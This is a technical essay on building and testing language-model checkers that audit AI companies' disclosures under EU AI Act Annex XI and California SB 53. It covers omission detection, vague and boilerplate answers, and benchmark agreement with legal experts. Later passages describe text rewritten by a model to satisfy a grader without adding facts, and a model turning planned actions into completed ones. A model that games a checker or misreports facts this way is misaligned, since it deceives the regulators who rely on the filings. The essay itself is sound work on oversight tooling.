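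Even these methods miss most omissions on the test notes. Suppose 20 of 100 notes omit something. At the pipeline's rates, it would flag about five of those 20 and two of the other 80. About 15 of the 93 unflagged notes, or 16%, would still have an omission, only slightly below the 20% among all 100 notes. A flag is therefore quite informative, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that a note is complete.

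The results on real notes also show why a checker needs testing on the documents it will read. Both methods flagged far more notes of every kind when Fox and colleagues ran them on notes from three commercial scribes. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because the reviewers who cleared those notes could have missed omissions. The pipeline judged about two facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. When it flagged notes with a known omission, about three in four flags named the same fact that the reviewers had found.

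Both methods failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. Doctors often record a finding twice, for example under the examination and again in the reasoning behind a diagnosis. When Fox and colleagues removed the main statement but left the second mention, the pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same rate as on complete notes. The remaining mention was almost always under a different heading, where a reader would not look for it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

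### What the laws' own lists provide

A judge checking a medical note has to work out which facts the note should contain. For AI documentation, Annex XI of the EU AI Act and section 22757.12 of SB 53 already specify much of this. Instead of asking only whether anything is missing, the judge can therefore ask specific questions such as "Does the filing state the licence?" and "Does the framework describe how the company responds to incidents?"

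Asking a judge for a separate verdict on each item helps more than giving it the list. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge a list of facts but still asked for a single score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact on a similar list raised the paired score to 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts can hide an omission. Complete test notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so no cut-off separated them well. A Californian framework that covered 19 of 20 items would score 95%, even if the missing item was the security of model weights. A checker should name each missing item before giving any percentage.

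The list should come from the text of the law rather than a language model's general knowledge of it, and a person should compare the list with the law clause by clause. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were given a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model tested scored an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.48 when it had to list every word that fitted. In a separate test, models reviewing a finished list were six to seven times more likely to notice a wrong entry than a missing one. Reasoning before answering closed the gap for simple rules like these, but a model asked to review a legal checklist would tend to overlook a missing duty.

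The legal lists may have another advantage over medical ones. Doctors can properly leave minor details out of a note, so the pipeline ignored missing facts unless they were critical. When Fox and colleagues also counted moderately important facts, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the pipeline then flagged 35.7% of complete notes. A provider covered by Annex XI must include even details such as the licence and the release date, so a legal checker can flag any missing item that clearly applies without first judging its importance. This suggests that detection could be higher on filings than on medical notes at the same rate of false alarms, but nobody seems to have published a test on either law's items.

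Checking only for missing facts can let false ones through. The pipeline's paired score on added or altered facts was only 0.661, below the scores of all eight simple judges, because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact. A filing full of false claims could pass such a check, so anyone concerned about accuracy needs to check it separately.

### What the lists do not cover

A filing can leave out part of an item and still look complete. In the clinical study, the single prompt flagged 53.3% of notes when a fact was missing entirely, but only 27.9% when a fragment of it remained. The same could happen with Annex XI's long sentence on training data, unless the list splits it into small items. Asking the model to "check all parts" isn't enough, because that returns to the open-ended question that models answer badly.

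Conditional items remain a problem, because a filing that never mentions adversarial testing may come from a provider that did none or from one that did some and didn't report it. The checker should return "unknown" and suggest a question for the provider, such as "Did you carry out any adversarial testing of this model?" A regulator could remove the ambiguity by asking providers to write "none" wherever an item doesn't apply to them.

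Neither law's list of required disclosures can name the evaluations that a particular developer ran. Suppose a large developer tests a model five times for dangerous capabilities but publishes summaries of only three tests, leaving out the two with the most worrying results. Its transparency report contains summaries of risk assessments, so that item on the list looks complete. To detect the omission, a checker would need a second list of the evaluations to expect.

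Other documents can supply a list of the evaluations to expect in a report. A developer's framework often names the tests the developer will run, the report on its previous model shows which tests it ran last time, and outside evaluators sometimes publish their own findings. A language model can extract the evaluations from these sources without seeing the new report, then look for each one in the report. For example, a list drawn from xAI's August 2025 framework would have included a score on MASK, the honesty test, for the company's next model. The clinical study used the same pipeline, with a transcript instead of a framework.

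A gap found this way is a reason to ask why, because the developer may have replaced the test or decided that it didn't apply. If a developer never mentions an evaluation in any published document, only someone with access to the company's internal records, or to people who know about the evaluation, could discover it.

A checker may overlook a valid disclosure because it appears in an unexpected place. This is the opposite of the problem in the clinical study, where a second mention hid an omission. For example, a provider might leave the Form's energy field empty but give the figure in a paragraph about its data centres. Annex XI requires the documentation to contain the information but doesn't specify where, so "missing" would be wrong. The empty field still matters, though, because an official comparing thirty providers would look there for the figure.

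The checker can distinguish a missing disclosure from a misplaced one by checking whether each item is anywhere in the filing and whether it is in the expected field or section. If an item is in the filing but not where expected, the checker should report "present elsewhere" and give the location. Californian frameworks have no standard sections, so the second check makes sense only when the developer's own headings indicate that a section covers the subject. For example, the checker should flag a section called "Incident response" that contains nothing about responding to incidents, even if another section covers the subject.

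### Three causes of a "missing" verdict

A checker may report an item as missing because the developer left it out, because the search failed to find it, or because the answer is in a document that nobody gave the checker. The checker cannot distinguish these cases, but they call for very different reactions, and only the first is a fault in the filing.

| Cause | Test | Verdict if the test confirms it |
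|---|---|---|
| The answer is in a document the checker didn't have | Compare the documents loaded with those the law requires and those the filing refers to | "Not checked", with the name of the document |
| The search failed | Search the full text again with different wording, and require an exact quotation | The grade that the newly found passage deserves |
| The developer left it out | After the other two tests, have a person read the closest passages and ask the developer for the location | "Missing" |

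It makes sense to look for absent documents first because this test takes the least work. A program can collect every reference in the filing to another document, such as "see our system card" or a web link, and compare them with the list of files the checker loaded. The person running the check should also confirm whom the provider prepared the filing for and, if it answers an AI Office request, what officials asked for. A checker working from public documents can't give a verdict on California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

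The model's confidence is a poor guide here. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether language models can tell if documents are up to date. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only reviewer that still caught errors without a record to check against, but it also flagged all 42 answers that the answer key marked as correct. The key has flaws, according to the paper, so these flags don't give a reliable false-alarm rate. They do show that a model may produce flags freely without the document that would support them. The program around the model should therefore keep track of the documents and block a "missing" verdict when a required one isn't available.

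The checker should search again for each item it has marked missing, using a different method in case the first search failed. If it first searched fragments, it should now read whole chapters. It should also search for the developer's own terms, taken from the headings and definitions in the filing. The pipeline in the clinical study similarly rechecks every fact it has judged absent, and accepts a fact as present only with a quotation from the note. The quotation matters because a model that has to look twice may start to accept passages that are merely related. This step adds little work because it covers only the flagged items.

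A designer can also measure how often the search fails before using the checker on real cases. One way is to copy a filing that lacks an item, insert a sentence that supplies it, and run the search again. If the checker still reports the item as missing, the search has failed. The designer should repeat this for every item, putting the sentence in several places, including an appendix and a section on another subject. Plain wording would make the test too easy, so it's better to borrow sentences from other companies' filings.

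The reverse test removes the answer to an item from a filing that contains it, to see whether the checker detects the omission. In the clinical study, 55 removals failed, which is a reason to search the rest of the document for the same information before trusting the result. Otherwise the checker may correctly find a second mention, and the designer will record that correct finding as a mistake.

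Checking the text can't prove that a developer left something out, because the check may have missed a sentence, but ruling out other explanations increases confidence that it did. A "missing" verdict should list the documents searched and quote the closest passage, so that a reviewer can see what the checker rejected. For third-party risk assessment in xAI's framework, that passage would be the sentence about SOC 2 security audits, unless the search found something closer, and a reviewer could agree or disagree with the verdict in a few seconds.

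The last step is to ask the developer where the information is. A developer that has disclosed it can easily reply with a page number, which also shows the designer where the search went wrong. If the developer can't point to a passage, the omission is about as certain as it can be. Until then, "not found in these documents" describes the result more accurately than "missing".

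## Detecting vague and boilerplate answers

When the search finds a passage on the right subject, the checker still has to decide whether it contains the facts a reader needs. Breaking this judgement into smaller signs that a program can compute, or that a model can support with a quotation, makes more sense than asking a language model how specific the passage is. People often disagree about how specific a passage is, and a bare "not specific enough" gives the developer nothing concrete to dispute.

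### Signs of a specific answer

Ordinary code can find the numbers, dates and units in a passage, and a language model can pick out named tests, standards and job titles. It is harder to tell whether these details are relevant to the item being checked. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety-related words. About three quarters of the models had safety-specific fields, and 256 included words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But the safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model, what failures it observed, or what kind of misuse makes the safeguards fail. A checker can look for these three details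 in any claim about safety testing.

A good description also says who does what, and when. The checker can ask the model to fill in a short form with the actor, the action, and the trigger or deadline, quoting the passage for each and leaving a field blank if the passage doesn't supply it. "A formal review takes place before release" has an action and a time but no actor. "Our teams" should also count as a blank actor, because the phrase could apply to any company.

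Commitments are worth checking for separately from specific details, because a paragraph can contain a firm commitment with no detail, or plenty of detail about last year and no commitment. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of climate reporting by US-listed companies, uses different models to detect commitments, specific details and quantitative targets.

Hedges such as "may" and "as appropriate" are easy to count from a word list, but they are too common for the count to mean much. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that roughly 75% of sentences in the privacy policies of companies that offer language models contain at least one word such as "might" or "sometimes", so a checker that flagged every hedge would flag most sentences in those policies.

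A hedge is a problem when it weakens the company's commitment. "The model may help a novice to make a pathogen" is a candid statement of risk, and "staff may not copy the weights" is a ban. But when xAI writes in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", it leaves itself free to do nothing. The word list can therefore pick out candidate sentences, and the model can then check whether the company could do nothing and still keep its word. Undefined standards need a separate check, because a company can firmly promise to take "reasonable measures" without saying what they are. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) gives that phrase and "best efforts" as examples.

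To test whether a commitment could be shown to be broken, the checker can prompt the model to describe an event that would break it. If every event described depends on someone's opinion of what was "appropriate", the commitment is vague. The description should also include who could observe the event. Commitments to publish an evaluator's report within 30 days and to have a senior manager approve each release are both specific, but anyone can check the first, while only someone with internal records can check the second.

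Passing this test has limited legal meaning. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

The last sign is wording that closely matches other developers' filings. As in a fragment search, a program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, then compares it with sentences from those filings. The usual measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the program multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square root of each list's summed squares). A result of 1 means the program treats the sentences as equivalent, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

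This is the weakest of the signs. When Chae and colleagues compared model cards in a similar way, the cards clustered by developer. A company's boilerplate may therefore look original because its house style is distinctive. The comparison should leave out the developer's own earlier documents, which will nearly always be similar. A sentence can also score high without being boilerplate, for example if two companies follow the same security standard and both describe it correctly. It is safer to use the score only to choose sentences for a closer look.

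### The substitution test

Once the names of the company and its products are removed, a sentence is boilerplate if a rival could truthfully file the same sentence without changing its own practices. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* contains a good example: "We are committed to adopting state-of-the-art security and privacy technologies". Privacy policies often open with assurances like this, and a language model may mistake them for a description of what the company does.

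Without the condition about telling the truth, almost every sentence would fail the test. Any company could copy the sentence "we suspend access within four hours", but only a company that does so could file it honestly.

The test works better on descriptions and commitments than on facts. Two models can have the same licence and support the same languages, so identical answers to those items are no cause for concern. The test also works better on single sentences than on whole passages. A long answer may have nine general sentences and one that describes a real procedure, and the checker should grade the answer on that sentence.

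A sentence can be specific and still be boilerplate if it only repeats the law. "We report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days" has an actor, an action, a deadline and no hedge, and an investigator could show that the company had broken it. But SB 53 already imposes that duty on every frontier developer, so a reader learns nothing about this one. The checker should compare answers with the text of the statute as well as with rivals' filings, and label such sentences as restatements of the law.

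### Three answers to one item

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents. Here are three invented answers:

- Security centre: "Our security centre runs 24 hours a day in three countries. In 2025 it handled 4.1 million alerts and closed 99.7% of them within 30 minutes."
- Experienced teams: "We take safety incidents extremely seriously. When concerns arise, experienced teams from across the company work quickly to assess the situation and take appropriate action, and we use the lessons to strengthen our safeguards."
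- Head of safety: "Within four hours of confirming an incident, the head of safety suspends access to the model."

| Sign | Security centre | Experienced teams | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, named tests | Six | None | One |
| Who does what, and when | The centre closes alerts, within 30 minutes | "Teams" act "quickly" | The head of safety suspends access, within four hours |
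| Hedges that weaken the answer | None | "Appropriate" | None |
| Could someone show it to be false or broken? | Yes, from the centre's records | No | Yes, from the company's records |
| Likely closeness to rivals' wording | Low | High | Low |
| Could a rival truthfully file it unchanged? | No | Yes | Only with the same rule |
| Does it describe the response to a critical safety incident? | No | Barely | Yes |
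| Grade | Missing | Boilerplate | Specific |

In the answer about the security centre, the company never explains what it does when a model causes serious harm or escapes its control, and most of the centre's 4.1 million alerts would be routine events such as failed logins. The answer would still do very well on the first six rows alone, so the checker has to test relevance before it looks at any other sign. Its question should be as narrow as the item. "Does this passage state what the company does after a critical safety incident?" works better than "Is this passage about incidents?"

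The answer about the head of safety is half as long as the one about experienced teams, but a reader learns much more from it. A strict designer might also want to know when the company restores access. That would be a reason to add this fact to the item's list, and its absence would then count against both answers.

### How well models grade specificity

No published study appears to have tested whether language models can grade vagueness in Annex XI or SB 53 filings. The closest work on AI documentation is by Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, in *Simplifying software compliance* (2025). They turned Annex IV, the AI Act's list of required documentation for high-risk systems, into 65 yes-or-no questions and applied them to documentation for two prototypes, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs.

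The study compared two kinds of checker. The first asked ChatGPT to score the text from 1 to 5 on each question. The second, DoXpert, retrieved the most relevant paragraphs, had GPT-4 combine them into an answer, and computed a score for the depth of the explanation. It then multiplied this score by the relevance of the best paragraph, so that a deep explanation of the wrong subject would score low. Three legal experts answered the same questions about the finished documents.

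DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 63 of the 65 questions for the credit system and 55 for the medical one. A program that always answered "yes" would have agreed on 61 and 53. The experts mostly answered "yes" because the team had already revised the documents to fill the gaps, which left too few bad answers in the documents to test whether a checker could recognise them.

The experts disagreed on 22% of the questions for the credit system and 32% for the medical one, mostly because they differed on how much detail was enough. The medical documentation, for example, credited a dedicated team of data scientists without naming anyone. Most of the experts thought this failed to identify the people responsible, but one accepted it.

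DoXpert's scores for depth and relevance tended to be higher where the experts agreed. When a question they agreed on was compared with one they disagreed on, the agreed question scored higher about 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which score the team used. A low score therefore weakly suggests that people may dispute the verdict. The study covered only two documents and used models that are now several generations old, but using newer models won't settle how much detail is enough.

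*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) is closer in subject, but it measured how similar pairs of AI safety documents were, not how detailed. Three people scored the similarity on topics such as red-teaming and mostly agreed. The models' scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale. An error that large could cause a boilerplate answer to be rated as specific. The paper recommends the method only as an aid to human reviewers.

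Research on climate reporting has addressed vagueness more directly. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 studies, describes a dataset by Bingler and colleagues that labels paragraphs from company reports as specific or non-specific. A specific paragraph has "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" about matters such as goals and actions. The people who labelled the paragraphs barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A model trained on the labels reached an F1 of 77%, close to the scores of much simpler methods.

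General-purpose models do about as well on this dataset. In *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), the best open models scored 0.75 with instructions alone and 0.79 with five labelled examples. A better model might not score much higher, because it would have to reproduce labels on which the human labellers disagreed. For the same reason, anyone building a checker for SB 53 should first have several people grade the same answers, and rewrite the definitions until the graders mostly agree. Graders should find it easier to agree on whether an answer gives particular facts for each item than on whether a paragraph is "specific".

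*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) avoided such labels by comparing a model's ratings with an outside judgement of each company. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 the answers that 1,416 European companies gave to questions about emissions targets. The questions came from CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures, which had put 147 of the companies on its "A-List" of leaders. At the cut-off that best separated the two groups, the share of A-List companies rated above it was about 44 percentage points higher than the share of other companies.

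That is a good result, because CDP also uses dozens of other questions to compile its list. It applies best to the EU's Form, which also has set questions. It is weaker evidence for Californian frameworks, where the checker first has to find the answer. Another limitation is that the A-List reflects what companies have achieved as well as how clearly they describe it.

*DeepGreen* (2025), a study of Chinese companies, reports that the best model separated substantive from symbolic environmental statements about as well as trained analysts usually do. Companies it identified as greenwashing were also more likely to receive environmental penalties. SB 53 is too new for a comparable check against later violations.

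### Where model graders go wrong

A language model can rate fluent text as compliant even when it lacks the required information. In the first drafts that Sovrano and colleagues checked, about half of the required information was missing, yet ChatGPT-3.5 rated both drafts fully compliant. The credit documentation described no risk management system, but ChatGPT-3.5 reported an adequate one. The evidence it cited included an algorithm "known for its reliability", which has nothing to do with how a company manages risk. GPT-4 caught most of the gaps but overlooked about half of the information that was there.

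Models mistake mentions of a topic for answers to questions about it. One of the 65 questions was about how accurate the system was for specific groups of people. DoXpert found a passage on general fairness measures in the medical documentation and wrongly accepted it. When checking for installation instructions, ChatGPT-3.5 acknowledged that the text didn't explicitly mention any, but passed the item because the text included system requirements. A checker can make the same mistake with the answer about the security centre.

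Doubtful cases also tend to get a middle grade. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), a language model and two people graded text. Statistical tests found no clear difference between the model's grades and theirs on six of seven qualities. Yet the model tended to avoid the lowest grade and favour the middle ones, which good average agreement can hide. A documentation checker with the same tendency would grade boilerplate as merely "vague".

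How a program converts scores can make this worse. When Sovrano and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the experts, they counted any score of 3 or more as a "yes", so every partial answer passed. The "mentioned" label that Mamirov and colleagues used in the AI Transparency Atlas could also include doubtful answers.

A vote among several models won't correct an error they share. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different companies classified passages from 123 privacy policies, and all three agreed on 78% of the passages. According to the paper, the models probably share much of their training data, so their agreement doesn't establish that they were right.

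### Comparisons, examples and quotations

One remedy for bunched grades is to have the model compare answers instead of rating them one at a time. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with 24 others, then scored the answer by its expected share of wins. They measured the gap between the A-List companies and the rest by how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, as a share of the scale. The gap was 0.31 with comparisons and 0.18 with ratings that used one example.

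Comparisons improve on ratings less than it appears, because at the best cut-off they separated the two groups hardly any better. They mainly spread the scores out, whereas the ratings clustered at 3 and 4. A share of wins also only ranks the answers against each other, so if every company filed a vague framework, the least vague would still come first. A designer could compare each answer with a fixed reference answer that is only just specific enough to pass. This would grade each answer against a set standard, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI filings.

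Examples help, up to a point. When Chuang and colleagues added one example answer that deserved a 5, the gap between the groups rose from 0.12 to 0.18. A second example, which deserved a 3, added little. In Climate-Eval, five examples raised the best models' scores by 0.04. Some weaker models gained much more, and one rose from 0.39 to 0.66.

Written descriptions of each score did less well in the same climate study. They reduced the separation between the groups when used without an example and made almost no difference when used with one. A checker may therefore need more than definitions of "vague" and "specific", and it would be sensible to add at least one graded answer for each item.

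The checker can also require the exact words that state the decisive fact. For incident response, these might be the words that name the person who acts. The best evidence for this is indirect. In *HelpBench* (2026), a model graded advice on privacy, safety and security. Its scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.96 on factual criteria, but only 0.78 on more subjective criteria about how the advice was delivered. The researchers also had the model explain each verdict, and rewrote the descriptions of the subjective criteria when its explanations didn't match what they meant.

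Asking for an explanation does not always help. When Chuang and colleagues required a short explanation before each rating, the ratings separated the two groups less well, although explanations helped slightly with comparisons. If the model can't supply a quotation for a fact, the checker should treat that fact as absent.

Once the model has answered these narrow questions, ordinary code can assign the grade:

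1. If no passage answers the item's question, the answer is missing.
2. If the passage contains all the facts on the item's list, it is specific.
3. If some facts are absent but at least one relevant sentence passes the substitution test, it is vague.
4. If no relevant sentence passes, it is boilerplate.

The model then never assigns a grade itself, so it cannot default to the middle one. It can still get individual answers wrong, but a reviewer can see which answer produced the grade. As before, an open redaction needs its own record beside the result.

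### Documents drafted with language models

Developers can use language models to write their filings as well as to check them. This could make documentation clearer, but it also lets developers produce fluent, detailed-looking text with almost no effort.

Sovrano and colleagues used DoXpert to guide their revisions. They compiled drafts from IBM's public tutorials, ran the checker, added text wherever it found a gap, and ran it again. The credit documentation grew from 10 to 21 pages and the medical documentation from 9 to 19. They describe the additions as their own work, so the study covers people writing to satisfy a checker, not text written by a language model. The experts accepted most of the finished documents but never graded the first drafts, so the study can't show how much the extra pages helped.

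At least one kind of addition improved DoXpert's verdict more than the experts'. DoXpert had found no instructions for installing or using the systems, and it changed its verdict to "yes" after the team added links to some. For the medical system, two of the three experts still thought the instructions were missing or insufficient. Sovrano and colleagues defend DoXpert's verdict because the law doesn't require everything to be in one document. But DoXpert graded only the document, so it couldn't assess whether the links led to anything useful.

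Their measure of explanatory depth has a similar weakness. It scores "We use a bias-correction algorithm" lower than a longer answer, which explains that the algorithm compares the training data with "multiple diverse datasets" to keep predictions fair across groups. But the longer answer doesn't name the algorithm or the datasets, or give any results, and many companies could truthfully file either version.

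Chuang and colleagues tested machine-written text directly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers of 100 companies that were not on the A-List to make them seem greener, under three sets of instructions, and then had the same model grade the results:

| Version of the answers | Average rating (1 to 5) | Gap to A-List, ratings | Gap to A-List, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
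| Rewritten with the same facts and length | 3.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten with the same facts | 3.52 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten without limits | 3.59 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The model rated the rewritten answers almost the same as the A-List companies' answers when the rewriting instructions were to keep to the facts, with no limit on length. One company's original answer was a short, clumsy sentence about a 25% cut in refrigerant gas. The longer version added "advanced energy-efficient technologies" and a commitment to "environmental stewardship", neither of which a reader could check. Some rewrites that had to stay the same length as the original replaced useful information with general phrases.

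So text can satisfy a checker without informing a reader, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the improvement was genuine, because the model corrected grammar and spelling, especially for companies outside English-speaking countries. Some came from facts the model occasionally invented despite its instructions. No answer's score rose from 1 to 4. The same small model wrote and graded the text, so it may have scored its own style more highly.

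The invented facts matter more in a legal filing than in a study. When it was not constrained to be accurate, GPT-4o-mini often turned planned actions into completed ones. If a developer's drafting tool did this in an SB 53 framework, it could produce a materially false statement about catastrophic risk that looked more specific than the truth. No checker can detect this from the filing alone. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the facts in the finished draft against its notes, especially where the tense has changed from future to past.

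Comparing a company's wording with its rivals' is also less reliable when companies draft with language models. If several companies use the same model, their honest descriptions may start to sound alike. And a company can have a model reword a competitor's paragraph until the similarity score drops. The substitution test is more reliable because it depends on what the sentence claims.

Before relying on a checker, a designer can test how much writing quality affects its grades. A language model rewrites a set of real answers to read better without adding facts, a person confirms that the facts are the same, and the checker grades both versions. Any change in grade is an error. To reduce such errors, the checker could extract a plain list of facts from each answer and grade only the list. For the answer about experienced teams, that list would be nearly empty however well a model rewrote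 it.

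## How closely model verdicts match expert verdicts

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of model verdicts with those of legal experts for Annex XI, Annex XII, the Model Documentation Form or SB 53. The nearest evidence comes from tests on other parts of the EU AI Act. The most thorough is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), first posted in October 2025 and revised in February 2026.

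### How AIReg-Bench works

The test covers the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Companies rarely publish documentation for such systems, so the team had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional ones. The model first generated systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and monitoring students during exams. For each system and article, it then wrote instructions on whether and how the system should break the law. Finally, it wrote the excerpt as the provider's staff might, without commenting on compliance. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

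Each excerpt concerns one of five articles, on risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Three members of a six-person team, which ranged from a law student to qualified attorneys, read each excerpt. They scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and were expected to spend about 20 minutes on each. Their 360 scores included 56 ones and 111 fives. This spread makes the test more demanding than one on mostly complete documents.

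Ten language models, each given the text of the article, then scored the same excerpts. The team compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

One excerpt describes a traffic-safety system trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. According to the excerpt, outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The annotators gave the excerpt compliance scores of 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3.

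### Weighted kappa

The team's main measure of agreement is quadratically weighted kappa. It gives every disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the two scores, so a difference of two points costs four times as much as a difference of one. It then compares the total penalty with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the first rater's total for i times the second rater's total for j, divided by the number of items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

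Suppose an expert and a checker grade 40 items as missing (1), vague (2) or specific (3):

| | Checker: missing | Checker: vague | Checker: specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: missing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert: vague | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert: specific | 0 | 0 | 20 |

They differ by one step on 10 items, so the observed penalty is 10. By chance, they would differ by one step on 15 items and by two steps on 10, for a penalty of 15 × 1 + 10 × 4, or 55. Kappa is therefore 1 − 10/55, or about 0.82.

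The checker's kappa would beat that of seven of the ten models in AIReg-Bench, but the checker is no better than chance at telling missing answers from vague ones. Its kappa is high because it recognises every specific answer and because confusing neighbouring grades carries only a small penalty. Anyone who tests a documentation checker should therefore publish the full table of verdicts. Openly withheld answers also don't fit naturally on the scale, so they should be counted separately.

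### The results

The table gives each model's kappa, its average distance from the median human score, and how often it scored above or below that median:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean error (points) | Above experts | Below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
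| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa and GPT-5 the lowest mean error, while o3 mini was worst on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' median score exactly on 60% of the excerpts and came within one point of it on all but seven.

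GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when Marino and colleagues gave it only the article number, without the legal text. Legal training did not make up for a weaker model. Saul-54B, an open model fine-tuned on legal material, reached only 0.596, and its smaller version reached 0.183.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) put 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act to three off-the-shelf assistants and five purpose-built ones, and concluded that specialist development alone does not guarantee better answers. The questions tested knowledge of the law, which a checker needs, but not the ability to judge a filing. A regulator choosing a checker should still ask for results on documents like those it reviews before paying more for a "legal" model.

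### What it means to match a divided panel

The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, far above the 0.17 for people who labelled climate reports as specific or non-specific, but the team considers it too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six annotators account for much of the disagreement, because one usually scored low and the other high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The team rightly kept both annotators' scores, because dropping them after seeing the results would have made the law look clearer than it is.

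Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 compares the model with the lawyers' median verdict, which smooths out their individual habits, while the alpha of 0.651 compares individual lawyers with each other. The two numbers therefore don't show that the model agrees with the lawyers better than they agree with each other. A careful person measured against the median of three colleagues might also score well above 0.651.

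The median can also hide large disagreements between annotators. Three annotators scored one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5 on risk management. A model that answered 5 would match the median, while a model that answered 1 would be four points off, even though one annotator agreed with it. Matching the median shows that a model can predict the middle opinion of a small panel, but it doesn't show that this opinion is legally correct. No court had interpreted these articles when the team did its work.

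A fairer comparison leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the others. In this test, which used three annotators and 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. GPT-4o failed all three comparisons despite its kappa of 0.775, so a kappa that high doesn't show that a model could replace a human annotator.

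### Lenient models and harsher prompts

A checker that scores too generously is a particular problem for a regulator because it passes filings that an expert would question. In AIReg-Bench, o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini leaned towards high scores almost as strongly. All three did so despite being told to be "rigorous but fair", as were the other models.

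However, five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were slightly stricter than the experts on average. A small average difference can hide errors that cancel out. GPT-5's scores were only 0.067 points below the experts' on average, but it disagreed with them on 42.5% of the excerpts.

Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" lowered its scores without making it better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Its average excess over the experts fell from 0.458 points to 0.125, but its mean error rose from 0.558 to 0.642 and its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. Its rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the items regardless of the scores they use, fell from 0.842 to 0.791.

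Adjusting the pass mark may work better than changing the prompt. GPT-4o had the second-best rank correlation of the ten models, so it ordered the excerpts well, and its main error was scoring them too high. If experts grade a few dozen items first, the designer can set the pass mark where the model's verdicts best match the experts'. The designer would need to repeat this whenever the model changes.

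A vote among lenient models also won't solve the problem, because GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other (kappa of 0.92) much more closely than either agreed with the experts.

### What AIReg-Bench leaves out

AIReg-Bench tests whether a system complies with the law, given a description of it. Checks against Annex XI and SB 53 mostly test whether a company has described something at all. The team widened this difference by telling GPT-4.1 mini to avoid violations that reflect "errors in the technical documentation", such as lies and missing details. The traffic excerpt therefore states the system's worst failing, with percentages. A real company might instead have written that its data "covers a range of urban areas", and the benchmark provides almost no evidence on how a model would handle that sentence.

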